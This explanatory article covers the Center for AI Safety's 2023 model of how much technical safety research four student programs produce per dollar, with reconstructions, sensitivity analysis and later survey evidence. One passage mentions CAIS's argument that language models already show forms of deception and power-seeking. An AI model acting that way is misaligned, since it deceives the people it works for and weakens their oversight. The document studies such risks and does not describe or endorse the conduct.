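# The Center for AI Safety's 2023 cost-effectiveness model of student AI safety programs

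## What did the model set out to measure, and in what unit?

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a non-profit that works to reduce risks from artificial intelligence. On 10 July 2023 it published a model that estimates how much technical AI safety research four kinds of student program produce per dollar. Technical research means scientific work on making machine learning (ML) systems reliable and safe, as opposed to law, policy or advocacy. CAIS estimated that university student groups and undergraduate research stipends produce far more of this research per dollar than a summer course and a fellowship for high school students. The estimates are projections of whole careers, based on the judgement of CAIS staff and people who have run such programs.

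All four programs are field-building, which means they are meant to increase the number or quality of people in a research field, not to do the research itself. In a hiring notice on the EA Forum, oliver z wrote that CAIS conducts empirical safety research and also runs competitions, workshops, fellowships and summer programs. CAIS hoped that most ML researchers would learn the arguments for risks from AI, and that a good share of them would work on safety directly.

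The usual argument for field-building is that someone who draws several capable people into a field may get more research done that way than by doing research alone. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) makes this argument in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, and also cites surveys and conversations with people who now work on AI risk. This is a reason to fund field-building in general, but it doesn't help someone with $300,000 choose between a summer course and a student group, which is roughly the choice CAIS faced.

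### Why CAIS wanted an explicit model

CAIS commissioned the models mainly to help it prioritize field-building programs. It wanted to know which assumptions its view of a program depended on, what further information was worth gathering, how large a program should be, and how to split money between programs.

CAIS also hoped to make disagreements between organisations easier to locate. Two funders who disagree about a summer course may disagree about how many students go on to do research, or about which research is worth doing, and arguing about the course as a whole can hide the source of the disagreement. If both put their estimates into the same model, they can see which estimates differ and whether the differences change the result. CAIS thought few people in AI safety did this, partly because programs in global development or animal welfare are easier to evaluate.

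CAIS wanted the models to inform decisions without settling them, and thought a program with a low score might still deserve a place in a portfolio. It also warned that it did not necessarily endorse the numbers in full.

The work appeared as three posts on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and on LessWrong, a forum with many AI safety readers. The introductory post gives the reasons for modelling, defines the unit and compares student programs with programs for professionals. The second, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023), applies the method to students. The third applies it to three programs for professionals at ML conferences: a prize competition, a social event and a workshop.

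CAIS also released the model's code, *AI safety cost-effectiveness*, and a spreadsheet of definitions and inputs, *Documentation of parameter values for CAIS's cost-benefit models*. It published the EA Forum post under its own name, and nobody is credited in the acknowledgements with building the model. CAIS thanks Dan Hendrycks, its director, and Oliver Zhang for high-level guidance, Aron Lajko for research assistance, and anonymous practitioners for help with the inputs. Hendrycks only gave guidance early on and did a few sanity checks later.

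### The four programs

The Atlas Fellowship was a 10-day in-person program that gave selected high school students a scholarship and a chance to meet one another. CAIS describes it as a rationality program (training in clear reasoning and good judgement) with some AI safety content. It is by far the largest of the four programs, with a budget of $9 million in the model.

ML Safety Scholars (MLSS) was CAIS's own summer course on ML safety for undergraduates. By the time of the posts, CAIS had replaced it with Intro to ML Safety, which it expected to be more cost-effective.

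The student group is a composite of several real ones, meant to represent a high-cost, high-engagement group at a top university. CAIS says it modeled the group on HAIST, MAIA and SAIA, the AI safety groups at Harvard, MIT and Stanford. Unlike the other three programs, the group includes PhD students as well as undergraduates. CAIS counts only the students who are new to the group in a given year, about a third of those it expects to have meaningful contact with it.

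The undergraduate stipends come from the ML Safety Student Scholarship, which pays undergraduates who have found, or been matched with, an opportunity to do ML safety research. It is the smallest program, at $50,000.

CAIS evaluates all four programs as if they had not yet happened, so it treats their costs and numbers of participants as uncertain, even where it could have looked up what a past round cost. It did draw on recent rounds to choose its values.

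### The quality-adjusted research year

A program that produces ten PhD students and a program that produces one professor need a common measure. CAIS's is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY, a name that echoes the quality-adjusted life year of health economics. One QARY is a year of research that meets all of these conditions:

- It is a full year of labour, which CAIS sets at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks.
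- A research scientist does the work.
- The scientist is of average ability for the ML research community.
- The topic is as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which is research on making models withstand inputs designed to make them fail.
- The scientist is at peak productivity.
- The work happens now.
- The scientist stays in the AI profession.

Hardly any real year of research meets these conditions, but they only serve as a reference point from which CAIS scales other work up or down.

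*Scientist-equivalence*, one of three scaling weights with their own definitions, is the value of an hour's work by one type of researcher relative to an hour by a research scientist. CAIS sets it at 1 for scientists, 10 for professors, and 0.1 for both engineers and PhD students. Taken literally, these values make an hour of a professor's work worth a hundred hours of an engineer's.

*Ability* means research ability relative to the ML research community, whose average is 1. A student's ability is what CAIS would expect it to be if the student became a researcher, which is hard to guess from a high school or undergraduate record. CAIS accepted that publication records might, in hindsight, justify ability scores that differ by several orders of magnitude, but it did not think anyone could be nearly so confident in advance.

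*Research relevance* is the value to AI safety of an hour spent on a topic, relative to an hour spent on adversarial robustness. CAIS gives a 10 to research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model, and a 0 to topics it considers of limited relevance to safety.

The model multiplies the weights, so an engineer of average ability who spends a full year on trojans research, now and at peak productivity, produces 0.1 × 1 × 10 = 1 QARY, as much as the reference scientist working on adversarial robustness. A professor in the same position produces 100. CAIS defines each weight as the rate at which it would trade one kind of hour for another, so the weights reflect CAIS's preferences. Someone who thinks good engineers are the bottleneck in safety research would want to change the engineer weight of 0.1 before reading the results.

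To get from single years to a career, CAIS adds up research over the 60 years after a program starts. In symbols (the letters are shorthand for the names CAIS uses):

$$\text{QARYs per participant} = s \times a \times \int_0^{60} h(t)\, r(t)\, p(t)\, d(t)\, k(t)\, dt$$

Here $t$ is the number of years since the program began, and $s$ and $a$ are scientist-equivalence and ability. CAIS treats these two as constant over a career, which is why they sit outside the integral. (This is a simplification even within the model. CAIS handles the years of a PhD separately from the years after it, because a student's expected scientist-equivalence rises at graduation.) The factors inside the integral change with time:

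- $h(t)$ is research labour, the rate at which the participant does research, where 1 means full time. It is 0 before a research career starts.
- $r(t)$ is the relevance of the topic the participant is working on at that point.
- $p(t)$ is productivity relative to the participant's own peak.
- $d(t)$ is the time discount. CAIS's default research discount rate is 20%, so a year of research loses a fifth of its value for each year of delay. Research five years away counts for about 0.33 of its present value, and research ten years away for about 0.11.
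- $k(t)$ is the probability that the participant is still in the AI profession.

The integral multiplies these five factors at each moment and sums the results over the 60 years. If any factor is zero, the product is zero, so a brilliant and productive researcher working on a topic of relevance 0 contributes nothing.

CAIS runs this calculation twice for each program, once assuming the program takes place and once assuming it doesn't. The difference, summed over all participants, is the *counterfactual benefit*. A student who would have done the same safety research anyway adds nothing to this benefit, however good the research. CAIS then divides the benefit by the program's expected cost and compares programs by the result, in QARYs per $1 million.

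### A worked example

CAIS introduces the arithmetic in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* with a hypothetical program that costs $200,000 and supports 10 undergraduates. Each student will graduate in 2 years and retire in 60, which leaves 58 working years. Each has average ability and a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, so scientist-equivalence is 0.02. For simplicity, CAIS also assumes that everyone is always at peak productivity, nobody leaves AI and there is no time discount.

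With the program, participants work on adversarial robustness, at relevance 1. Without it, they work on something of relevance 0. So each participant yields

$$0.02 \times 1 \times \int_2^{60} 1 \, dt = 0.02 \times 58 = 1.16 \text{ QARYs}$$

with the program, and 0 without it. Ten participants make 11.6 QARYs. Dividing by 0.2, the cost in millions of dollars, gives 58 QARYs per $1 million. (That this equals the number of working years is a coincidence of the inputs.)

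The 1.16 QARYs per student is an average over very unequal outcomes. A student either becomes a scientist and produces 58 QARYs, or doesn't and produces none. If the ten students' chances are independent, the probability that none of them becomes a scientist, and that the program therefore produces nothing by this measure, is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%. The program's value lies in the remaining 18%. That is a good reason to fund it, but one cohort with no scientists would be weak evidence against the estimate.

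The example also makes the program look better than it should. A 20-year-old participant would have to keep working until 80, and without a discount those last decades count as much as the first. If the default 20% discount is restored and nothing else changes, the 58 years are worth about 2.9 present years, and the result falls from 58 QARYs per $1 million to about 2.9. Nearly all of that comes from the first ten or fifteen years of the career.

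### Why this unit, and what it leaves out

CAIS chose to measure the research that programs produce rather than how much they reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. CAIS ultimately cares about reducing this risk, which is much of the concern behind AI safety, and it considered measuring programs by how many hundredths of a percentage point they take off it. That would allow comparison with almost anything else a funder might support, but it would require strong assumptions about how research improves safety.

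Stopping there is practical because an organiser can ask how many students a program reaches, how many go on to a PhD and what they work on. Some of the answers are available within a year or two, soon enough to change the next round of the program, whereas nobody can check an estimate of reduced extinction risk that quickly.

Still, the QARY relies on a judgment about which research makes AI safer, and by how much, as when it rates trojans research at 10 and adversarial robustness at 1. That judgment is in the relevance weight, where a critic can at least find it and replace it.

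CAIS considered the QARY's narrow focus on research its most important limitation. The unit implicitly gives no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists and military leaders, or to that of a student group member who becomes a government adviser on AI, even if the group was the reason. Within research, it measures weighted labour, not output, so CAIS suggested that high-impact citations might be a better measure for evaluating a research lab. CAIS saw two partial remedies: modelling how QARYs lead to citations or to lower existential risk, or setting an exchange rate between QARYs and other goods so that a funder's priorities at least stay consistent. The second is less work, but it requires deciding how many research years a good piece of legislation is worth.

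The model also estimates each program's effect separately. A student might join a university group, take a stipend the next summer and start a safety PhD because of both. Separate estimates can't show how much the group and the stipend depend on each other. CAIS says its models may miss such interactions, as well as threshold effects (where a program achieves little until it reaches a certain size) and diffuse effects that wouldn't be visible in any one participant's career.

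The choice of unit disadvantages Atlas most. The program aimed to do more than produce safety researchers, but CAIS says it did not count those other aims. The Atlas estimate therefore compares the program's full $9 million cost with only the technical safety research that CAIS expected it to produce.

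## How does the model get from a budget to research years?

CAIS begins with the simple example from its post, in which every participant is worth 1.16 QARYs, and swaps the simple assumptions for detailed ones in four stages. It puts in each program's costs and number of participants, then the participants' career prospects, then their ability and research topics, and finally the timing of their research. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* gives these results after each stage, in QARYs per $1 million:

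| Stage | Atlas | MLSS | Student group | Undergraduate stipends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs and participants | 15 | 190 | 520 | 560 |
| Career pipeline and scientist-equivalence | 39 | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
| Ability and research relevance | 340 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| Productivity, leaving the field and discounting | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

Only the bottom row is CAIS's estimate. The rows above it are intermediate results that still depend on some of the simple assumptions. For example, the 18,000 for stipends holds only if research done 50 years from now is worth as much as research done today and if nobody ever leaves the AI field.

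The programs rank in the same order in every row, so cost per participant alone produces CAIS's ranking. The later stages change the ratios between programs, some of them a lot. Stipends and the student group have almost the same cost per participant, but stipends end up more than twice as cost-effective. MLSS's lead over Atlas shrinks from a factor of about 13 to a factor of 4.

### How the code handles the stages

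The Center for AI Safety (CAIS)'s code repository has a folder of inputs for each program, a folder of models, and scripts that feed the inputs into the models. CAIS released the code under the MIT license, which lets anyone reuse it. CAIS thought other organisations could easily adapt the student model to fields besides AI safety.

*Parameters*, the guide to the input files, explains how the stages fit together. Each stage has two sets of inputs, one with the program and one without. To move to the next stage, the code copies the existing inputs and overwrites the ones that CAIS wants to make more realistic. Many of the new values are probability distributions. In the guide's sample code, the chance that a student seriously pursues AI safety starts as a flat 2% and then becomes a distribution centred on 10%, with most of its weight between about 7% and 13%. (The sample is a simplified illustration,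 so these aren't necessarily the values CAIS used for any program.)

The parameter sheet from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has separate tabs for the inputs, the quantities the model calculates from them, and the definitions CAIS considered most contentious or hardest to make precise.

### Costs and participants

CAIS gives each program a target budget and divides it into fixed and variable costs. Fixed costs, such as buying property or devising the program, stay the same however many students take part. Variable costs, such as stipends and advertising, grow with the number of students. CAIS subtracts the expected fixed costs from the budget, and the remainder determines how many students the program can support.

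The code guide happens to include the line that sets the variable cost of one MLSS student, which makes it possible to work this stage through by hand. CAIS doesn't set out the calculation itself, so what follows is a reconstruction. The cost per student is

$$\frac{\$10{,}000 + 7 \times \$4{,}500}{7} \approx \$5{,}900$$

MLSS has $325,000 for variable costs, which pays for about 55 students. At 1.16 QARYs each, they produce about 64 QARYs, which matches the benefit CAIS reports for MLSS at this stage. Dividing by the full budget of $0.33 million gives about 190 QARYs per $1 million, which also matches CAIS's figure.

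The numbers in the code line fit the course as CAIS ran it. Woodside, who managed the course, reports in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that students received $4,500 for nine weeks. The other $10,000 looks like the cost of one teaching assistant for every seven students, though the guide doesn't label it. Woodside thanks nine teaching assistants and counts 63 graduates, or seven per assistant. The course admitted just over 100 students and 41 dropped out, so the model's 55 students are much closer to the number who finished than to the number who started. That makes some sense for a cost estimate, because students who dropped out didn't get their final stipends.

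Dividing the other three programs' QARYs at this stage by 1.16 also gives a rough number of participants for each. The last two columns below contain reconstructions of this kind.

| Program | Budget | Fixed costs | Variable costs | Participants (approx.) | Budget per participant (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | $9,000,000 | $1,360,000 | $7,640,000 | 112 | $80,000 |
| MLSS | $330,000 | $4,800 | $325,000 | 55 | $6,000 |
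| Student group | $350,000 | $68,000 | $282,000 | 155 | $2,300 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | $1,900 | $48,000 | 24 | $2,100 |

Since every participant is still worth the same 1.16 QARYs, these differences in cost per participant explain the entire first row of results. A given budget supports a definite number of students in Atlas, MLSS and the stipends, but CAIS can't know how many people will attend the student group even if it knows what the group will spend. Spending is uncertain for all four programs because CAIS models staff hours as varying around a target.

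Most of Atlas's cost per participant probably comes from its scholarships. The fellowship's first announcement, *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (2022), offered about 100 students $50,000 each, plus an all-expenses-paid summer program. The second year's announcement, which had the same title, offered $10,000. CAIS acknowledged that relying on recent rounds might put Atlas at a disadvantage, because payments to participants were about to be cut.

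If Atlas's $9 million budget assumes $50,000 scholarships, reducing them to $10,000 would save roughly $4.5 million. That would double Atlas's final result from 4.7 to about 9.5 QARYs per $1 million, provided the smaller scholarships attracted equally promising students. The result would still be only half of MLSS's 19.

### Career prospects

CAIS replaces the simple example's flat 2% chance of becoming a research scientist with a pipeline. A student must first pursue technical ML safety seriously, for instance by getting a relevant research internship. The student must then get a post at a well-known research institution, with or without first going through a top PhD program. CAIS estimates the probability of each step and weights the possible careers by scientist-equivalence.

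The professor's weight of 10 has a large effect on what a PhD is worth. During the degree, a student counts as 0.1 of a scientist. At graduation CAIS replaces this with the expected value of whatever job comes next:

$$P(\text{scientist}) \times 1 + P(\text{professor}) \times 10 + P(\text{engineer}) \times 0.1 \approx 0.67$$

The expected value of the student's work per hour rises almost sevenfold at graduation, to 0.67. Many combinations of probabilities would give that figure. In one invented example, a graduate has a 15% chance of becoming a scientist, a 5% chance of becoming a professor and a 20% chance of becoming an engineer. These chances contribute 0.15, 0.5 and 0.02 to the expected value, so about three quarters of it comes from the 5% chance of a professorship. Whatever probabilities CAIS used, the chance of a professorship can't exceed 6.7%, because a higher chance would contribute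 more than 0.67 by itself.

The pipeline raises the estimate for stipends most, from 560 to 2,600 QARYs per $1 million. This is plausible for students who already have a research opportunity when they receive the money, since finding one is much of the first hurdle. Atlas rises from 15 to 39 and MLSS from 190 to 270. The student group falls from 520 to 470 because CAIS's detailed estimates for its members yield slightly fewer QARYs than the flat 2% chance they replace.

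Some of Atlas's gain comes from deliberately optimistic inputs. CAIS approached the fellowship's key organizers, but they were too busy to discuss the inputs, so CAIS leaned towards optimism where it was very unsure. In particular, it gave Atlas participants who skip a PhD a much higher scientist-equivalence than comparable participants in the other programs.

### Ability and research topics

CAIS estimates that average ability is similar across the programs. Participants average about 1.1 in Atlas and 0.9 in MLSS. Stipend recipients and the undergraduates in the student group average about 1, and the group's PhD students about 1.5. These averages depend on each program's size, since a selective program that takes more students will usually have to accept weaker ones.

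Research topics matter much more. When CAIS replaces the simple example's topics with its own estimates of what participants would work on with and without each program, cost-effectiveness rises about 9-fold for Atlas, 7-fold for the stipends, 6-fold for the student group and just under 4-fold for MLSS. Ability can explain only a small part of these increases. Dividing out its effect leaves a factor of about 8 for Atlas, 7 for the stipends and 4 for MLSS.

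CAIS expects some of the students who join before a PhD to move away from highly relevant topics once they finish the degree, so the model gives their later research less weight.

The best account of how CAIS turns a change of topic into a number is in the companion post on professionals, Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023). Its example is a competition on detecting trojans, a topic with a relevance of 10. CAIS believed that, without the competition, the scientists, professors and PhD students who entered would be split evenly between relevant trojans research and topics with a relevance of 0.1. Their average relevance would be

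$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 5.05$$

CAIS then assumed that the competition moves 2% of the entrants' later research to trojans. This raises the average from 5.05 to about 5.15, which is 2% of the way to 10. Apart from the work done for the competition itself, the whole benefit comes from this increase of 0.1, applied to many years of research. The entrants were already doing a lot of relevant work, which CAIS does not count as a benefit of the competition.

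For each professional program, CAIS asked practitioners what topics participants were working on and how the program might have changed those topics, then adjusted the answers to make them consistent with one another. It called this "not a robust method" for such an important input and recommended that future assessments compare participants' research records before and after a program with those of a control group.

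### The timing of research

The earlier stages count a year of research the same whenever it happens. In the final stage, CAIS adjusts for changes in productivity over a career, the chance that someone leaves AI, and its 20% research discount rate. These adjustments reduce cost-effectiveness by a factor of about 70 for Atlas, 50 for MLSS and the stipends, and 20 for the student group.

The falls are so large because most of the research happens years in the future. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) notes in its introductory post that a student about to start the third year of an undergraduate degree would finish a PhD in roughly eight years. At a 20% discount rate, about six years of research at that point equal one year of research now. Research done before graduation doesn't make up for this, because CAIS counts a PhD student as a tenth of a scientist and assumes that a student halfway through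 the degree is only about half as productive as at the peak of their career.

A few years' delay can therefore greatly reduce the value of research. Suppose someone does research at a constant rate until year 60. Discounting alone reduces the value of that career to about a twentieth if it begins in year 2, and to about a seventieth if it begins in year 8. CAIS's career paths are more complicated, but timing also explains why the programs' benefits shrink by different amounts. Atlas participants are still in high school and start research late. Some members of the student group are already doing PhDs, so part of the group's benefit arrives soon. MLSS students and stipend recipients are undergraduates on similar schedules, so the two programs' benefits fall by nearly the same factor.

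The average student in the reconstructed MLSS class of 55 starts at 1.16 QARYs. This rises to about 1.6 after the career pipeline and about 6.2 once ability and topics are included. The final stage reduces it to about 0.12, or roughly six weeks of the reference scientist's work.

### The final ranking

In total, CAIS estimates that the student group produces 50 QARYs, Atlas 43, the stipends 17 and MLSS 6.4. The ranking changes when CAIS divides by cost. The stipends then come first at 340 QARYs per $1 million, followed by the student group at 140, MLSS at 19 and Atlas at 4.7. CAIS gives a main reason for each program's position but says no single factor explains the pattern.

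Atlas is less cost-effective than MLSS because it costs far more per participant. Based on the reconstructed numbers, an Atlas participant yields about 0.38 QARYs, three times as many as an MLSS student, but costs about 13 times as much.

MLSS's small effect on what its students go on to research hurts its result the most. CAIS assumed that MLSS students and members of the student group would work on equally relevant topics if neither program existed, so the difference comes from how much each program changes their research topics. Woodside's survey of the 2022 graduates makes a modest effect plausible, since 90% had already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety before the course, and 66% had read a book on AI safety. Still, 44 of the 63 said the course made them think AI safety was a more important problem. The survey covered only students who finished, and their views at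 the end of a summer are weak evidence of what they'll research years later.

The student group benefits from reaching many people for its cost and from including PhD students. CAIS includes the whole annual budget but counts only that year's new members, which may make the total look modest for a program of this size. Counting returning members too would raise the total, but it would count a student who stayed for three years three times.

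Undergraduate stipends do well at every stage of the model. They cost little per person, and recipients have good research prospects and work on topics CAIS considers relevant. By the reconstructed numbers, each recipient yields about 0.7 QARYs for about $2,100. CAIS's estimate is for a $50,000 program with around two dozen students, and a much larger program would have to find many more undergraduates with suitable research to do.

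## How far do the results depend on judgement?

CAIS ranks the stipends first, followed by the student group, MLSS and Atlas. Most of the inputs behind that ranking are second-hand guesses, made after what *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* calls "a short moment of thought". CAIS then adjusted the guesses to make them consistent with one another and to deal with disagreements between its staff and outside practitioners. It also redefined some inputs after the practitioners had given their numbers, so a few of those numbers are estimates of slightly different quantities from the ones in the model.

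Atlas's inputs are the weakest because CAIS chose them without the organizers' help. CAIS compensated by leaning towards optimistic inputs, and Atlas still came last, which makes its last place a little more credible. But CAIS was also optimistic about external programs in general, so the student group may have benefited too, while MLSS, CAIS's own course, would not have.

### The 20% discount rate

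CAIS discounts later research partly because many ML subfields grow exponentially at first, and a researcher who joins when there are 3 people in the field can influence its direction far more than one who joins when there are 300. For example, CAIS thinks mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, might now have 20% more researchers if it had started a year earlier. CAIS considers even a 30% discount rate plausible, and notes that believing in short timelines (that very capable AI will arrive soon) would also raise the rate.

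Others think safety research could become more valuable over time, because the most useful work has to wait for more advanced models and better concepts. CAIS accepted that better models would make some research more relevant, such as work on power-seeking by AI agents. But it argued that language models already showed forms of deception and power-seeking, so researchers could study small versions of the later problems. It added that benchmarks and evaluations would remain useful even if the design of AI systems changed.

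An undergraduate participant takes about eight years to finish a PhD, and by then the value of the graduate's work differs by a factor of about 26 between the two views. At CAIS's rate, $1/0.8^8 \approx 6$ research years at that point equal one now. If research instead gains 20% in value a year, $1/1.2^8 \approx 0.23$ of a year at that point equals one now.

Later data on the field's growth fit CAIS's discount rate quite well. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff work on technical AI safety, and that this number has grown by about 21% a year since 2010. If the value of an extra researcher is inversely proportional to the size of the field, 21% growth implies a discount rate of about 17%. One commenter pointed out that the count misses people who do safety research outside safety organisations. This affects the growth rate less than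 the total if the share of people missed stays about the same.

I don't think this supports a constant rate for 60 years, though.

Growth was slow until about 2020, so even the recent past doesn't follow one steady curve. Growth of 20% a year for 60 years would turn 600 people into about 34 million. The argument is also about the early stage of a particular topic. A student who finishes a PhD in 2031 can join a subfield that has 3 researchers then, and crowding in today's subfields is no reason to discount that work.

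How long the discount lasts makes a large difference. In the earlier example, someone does research at a constant rate until year 60, with no adjustment except the discount. If the 20% discount stops after year 10, so that later research loses no further value, a career that starts in year 8 becomes worth about 7.5 times as much as under CAIS's constant discount rate, while one that starts in year 2 becomes worth only 2.7 times as much. The early starter's advantage shrinks from a factor of 3.8 to 1.4, which would help Atlas and hurt the student group.

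Short timelines are another possible reason for a constant discount rate. If there is a 20% chance each year that human safety research stops mattering, its expected value falls by 20% a year. But justifying the whole 20% this way implies an 89% chance that such research no longer matters ten years after the program.

### Which comparisons the rate changes

For most pairs of student programs, changing the discount rate changes both estimates by similar amounts. The one exception CAIS found is the student group, which ranks first at very high rates and joint last at very low ones because its PhD students produce research soonest. A funder who discounts later research more heavily than CAIS does by default should therefore rate the group more highly than CAIS does, and one who discounts it less should rate the group lower.

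The discount rate matters more when a funder compares students with professionals, who can change their research immediately. At the default rate, CAIS estimates that student stipends produce 340 QARYs per $1 million, compared with 390 for the trojan-detection competition, 3,300 for a workshop at NeurIPS (a leading ML conference) and 29,000 for a social event there. The competition's estimate is only about 15% higher than the stipends', and the order is reversed before CAIS adjusts for discounting, productivity and people leaving AI, with the stipends at 18,000 and the competition at 5,500.

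The workshop and the social event are ahead of the stipends even before those adjustments. Their lead depends more on their low cost per participant, about $200 for the workshop and $15 for the social event. A funder couldn't get the social event's return of 29,000 on a large grant, because the event cost $5,200 in total and CAIS expected socials to scale much less well than workshops or prizes.

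### Short timelines and the value of students

By 2025, some organisers of university groups were planning around short timelines. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, from early 2025, argues that "fieldbuilding is on a deadline", because AI systems will do alignment research themselves once they can do nearly all remote work. It advises groups to favour graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute meaningfully within two or three years. This agrees with CAIS's result that PhD students make a group more valuable when research is urgent. A commenter disagreed, arguing that inexperienced people have often produced some of the best safety work and that undergraduates may be the better choice over two years.

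*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) says that short timelines weaken the case for programs aimed at high school students. For other groups, it reports many cases, from a grantmaker's experience, of people doing useful work within a year of getting involved, including some university students. One commenter reported the same of some high school students. If such cases are common, CAIS's model places the benefits too late. Correcting this would raise the estimates for all four programs, probably most for the youngest participants.

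There is also evidence that demand for new researchers may fall before today's students are ready. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people with good research judgement who can direct AI systems. They were already short of senior staff to supervise juniors. CAIS's model doesn't limit how many new researchers the field can absorb, so the hundredth new researcher of a given ability adds as much as the first.

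In 2026 Anthropic tested AI agents on the alignment task of training models to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. Results like this make it harder to value a year of human research in the 2030s. It could be worth very little if agents do the research without help, or a great deal if one person can direct hundreds of them, and the model's fixed 20% discount doesn't account for either possibility.

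### The relevance of research topics

CAIS tests relevance with an artificial scenario in which every student starts on topics of relevance 0 and, after the program, has some probability of moving to a topic of relevance 100. The model uses expected values, so a 10% chance of moving to relevance 100 counts the same as a 1% chance of moving to relevance 1,000, because both add 10 to the student's average relevance.

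The model multiplies the chance that a student changes topic by the new topic's relevance, so differences in these two estimates also multiply. Suppose one funder thinks a program gives each student a 1% chance of moving to a topic of relevance 10, which adds 0.1. Another thinks the chance is 10% and the topic has relevance 1,000, which adds 100. Their estimates of the program's benefit differ by a factor of 1,000, even if they agree about its cost, its students and their careers. CAIS thought plausible views could differ this much, since opinions about the value of research topics can differ by orders of magnitude.

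If CAIS has overstated the relevance gain from every program by a factor of 1,000, all four results fall by that factor and their order stays the same. The error would still matter to someone choosing between these programs and, say, a policy campaign. An error of that size in only some of the programs could change the order, because first and last place differ by a factor of 72.

An error of far less than a thousandfold in the estimate for one program can change the order. If CAIS has underestimated the student group by a factor of 2.4, the group ties with the stipends for first place. An underestimate by a factor of 4 would put Atlas level with MLSS, and one of about 7 would put MLSS level with the student group. Only a tie between Atlas and the stipends would take the full factor of 72. So the gap between the top two programs and the bottom two is fairly wide, but the order within each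 pair could easily be wrong.

Errors of this size are easy to make because the benefit comes from a change in relevance. Suppose students' average relevance rises from 2.0 to 2.2 during a course. If it would have risen to 2.1 without the course, the benefit is halved, and if it would have risen to 2.2, there is no benefit. Someone could estimate both averages to within 10% and still be badly wrong about the course's benefit.

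Disagreements about particular topics fall between shared and program-specific errors. A funder who gives trojans research a 1 instead of CAIS's 10 will lower the estimate for every program that leads students into it, especially the program that sends the largest share of its students there.

### Other inputs

CAIS also changed several inputs that it considered less contentious, in both directions:

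| Input | What CAIS changed | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist-equivalence | The gap between research scientists and other research jobs | 3.2 |
| Labour costs | Fixed hours of work on the program | 1.8 |
| Labour costs | Wages | 1.33 |
| Other fixed costs | Fixed costs apart from labour | 3.2 |
| Job prospects | A graduating student's chances of becoming a scientist, professor or engineer at a strong institution | 1.33 |

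CAIS called the results "surprisingly stable" on a logarithmic scale. Changing scientist-equivalence moved the student group's cost-effectiveness by a factor of about 3.2 or more, which CAIS attributed to the value it gives current PhD students. No other change affected any program that much.

Some of this stability was predictable from the inputs and ranges tested. Fixed costs are about 1.5% of MLSS's budget and 4% of the stipends', so tripling them leaves nearly all the money for students. Changing job prospects by a factor of 1.33 turns a 6% chance of a research post into 8% or 4.5%. Few people could predict a high school student's career that precisely, and such a small change was unlikely to affect the result much.

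On the logarithmic scale, a program's estimate can change by a factor of 2.4, enough to close the gap between the student group and the stipends, and still count as stable by CAIS's standard. Several small errors can together produce a larger change. If five of the numbers the model multiplies are each too low by a factor of 1.33, the result is too low by a factor of 4.2.

The tests show that moderate mistakes about wages or overheads are unlikely to explain why the stipends came out more cost-effective than Atlas. They don't test whether CAIS misjudged how much one particular program changes its students' careers, which is the more worrying possibility.

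### Survey evidence on careers

Coefficient Giving ran the largest survey that covers two of the four programs. In 2023 it asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to list the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them options. University groups appeared on 82 lists (25%) and Atlas on 6 (2%). *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* warns that the sample was ad hoc, that some respondents came through organisations that do this kind of work, and that a survey from a funder may have reminded people of programs that the funder supports.

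The survey doesn't divide its numbers by cost or by the number of people each program reached, so they support CAIS's ranking less than they first appear to. University groups had existed for years at many universities, and many of them were about effective altruism more broadly. Atlas had only opened in 2022, with about 100 places, and its students were barely out of high school. Six mentions may be a lot for a program that new, though some could have come from staff. Aric Floyd, who presents videos about AI, told the grantmaker that while teaching at Atlas he met the person who later recruited him. A count of participants' research years leaves out this kind of career effect.

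Khire, yix and colleagues report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* (2026) that more than 15 members of their group found roles in AI safety in one academic year, which they call an outlier. This shows that many members of a university group can go on to work in AI safety, but a funder can't tell from it how many would have found such roles without the group.

Surveys that ask what difference a program made rely on participants' own guesses. In *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* (2025), 19 participants in TARA, a part-time technical course, gave themselves on average a 41.8% chance of finishing the same curriculum alone. In a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, MATS alumni most often credited the fellowship with improving their skills (32 people), strengthening their résumés (30) and giving them professional connections (24). MATS treats the results as an upper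 bound on its impact, because successful alumni are more likely to reply and there is no control group.

*Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programs, not including CAIS's four programs. None of the 17 had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. In one MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have joined without a stipend. People that motivated might well have entered the field anyway, so a high placement rate may mostly reflect good selection.

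Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied that the fellowship's main aim is to get talented people into safety careers faster. CAIS's model includes this benefit too. At a 20% discount rate, bringing a whole research career forward by one year raises its value by 25%.

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who barely got into a program with people who barely missed. Application scores predict later success poorly, so the two groups should be similar at the start, and researchers could look up their jobs 18 months later without another survey. Most programs are too small to give a clear answer alone and would have to pool their data. Such a study could replace a guess in CAIS's model about what students would have done without the program. Suppose 10% of participants go into safety research. The program's effect is 5 percentage points if 5% of the near misses also do, but only 2 points if 8%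 do. The larger effect is 2.5 times the smaller, which is slightly more than the gap between the stipends and the student group.

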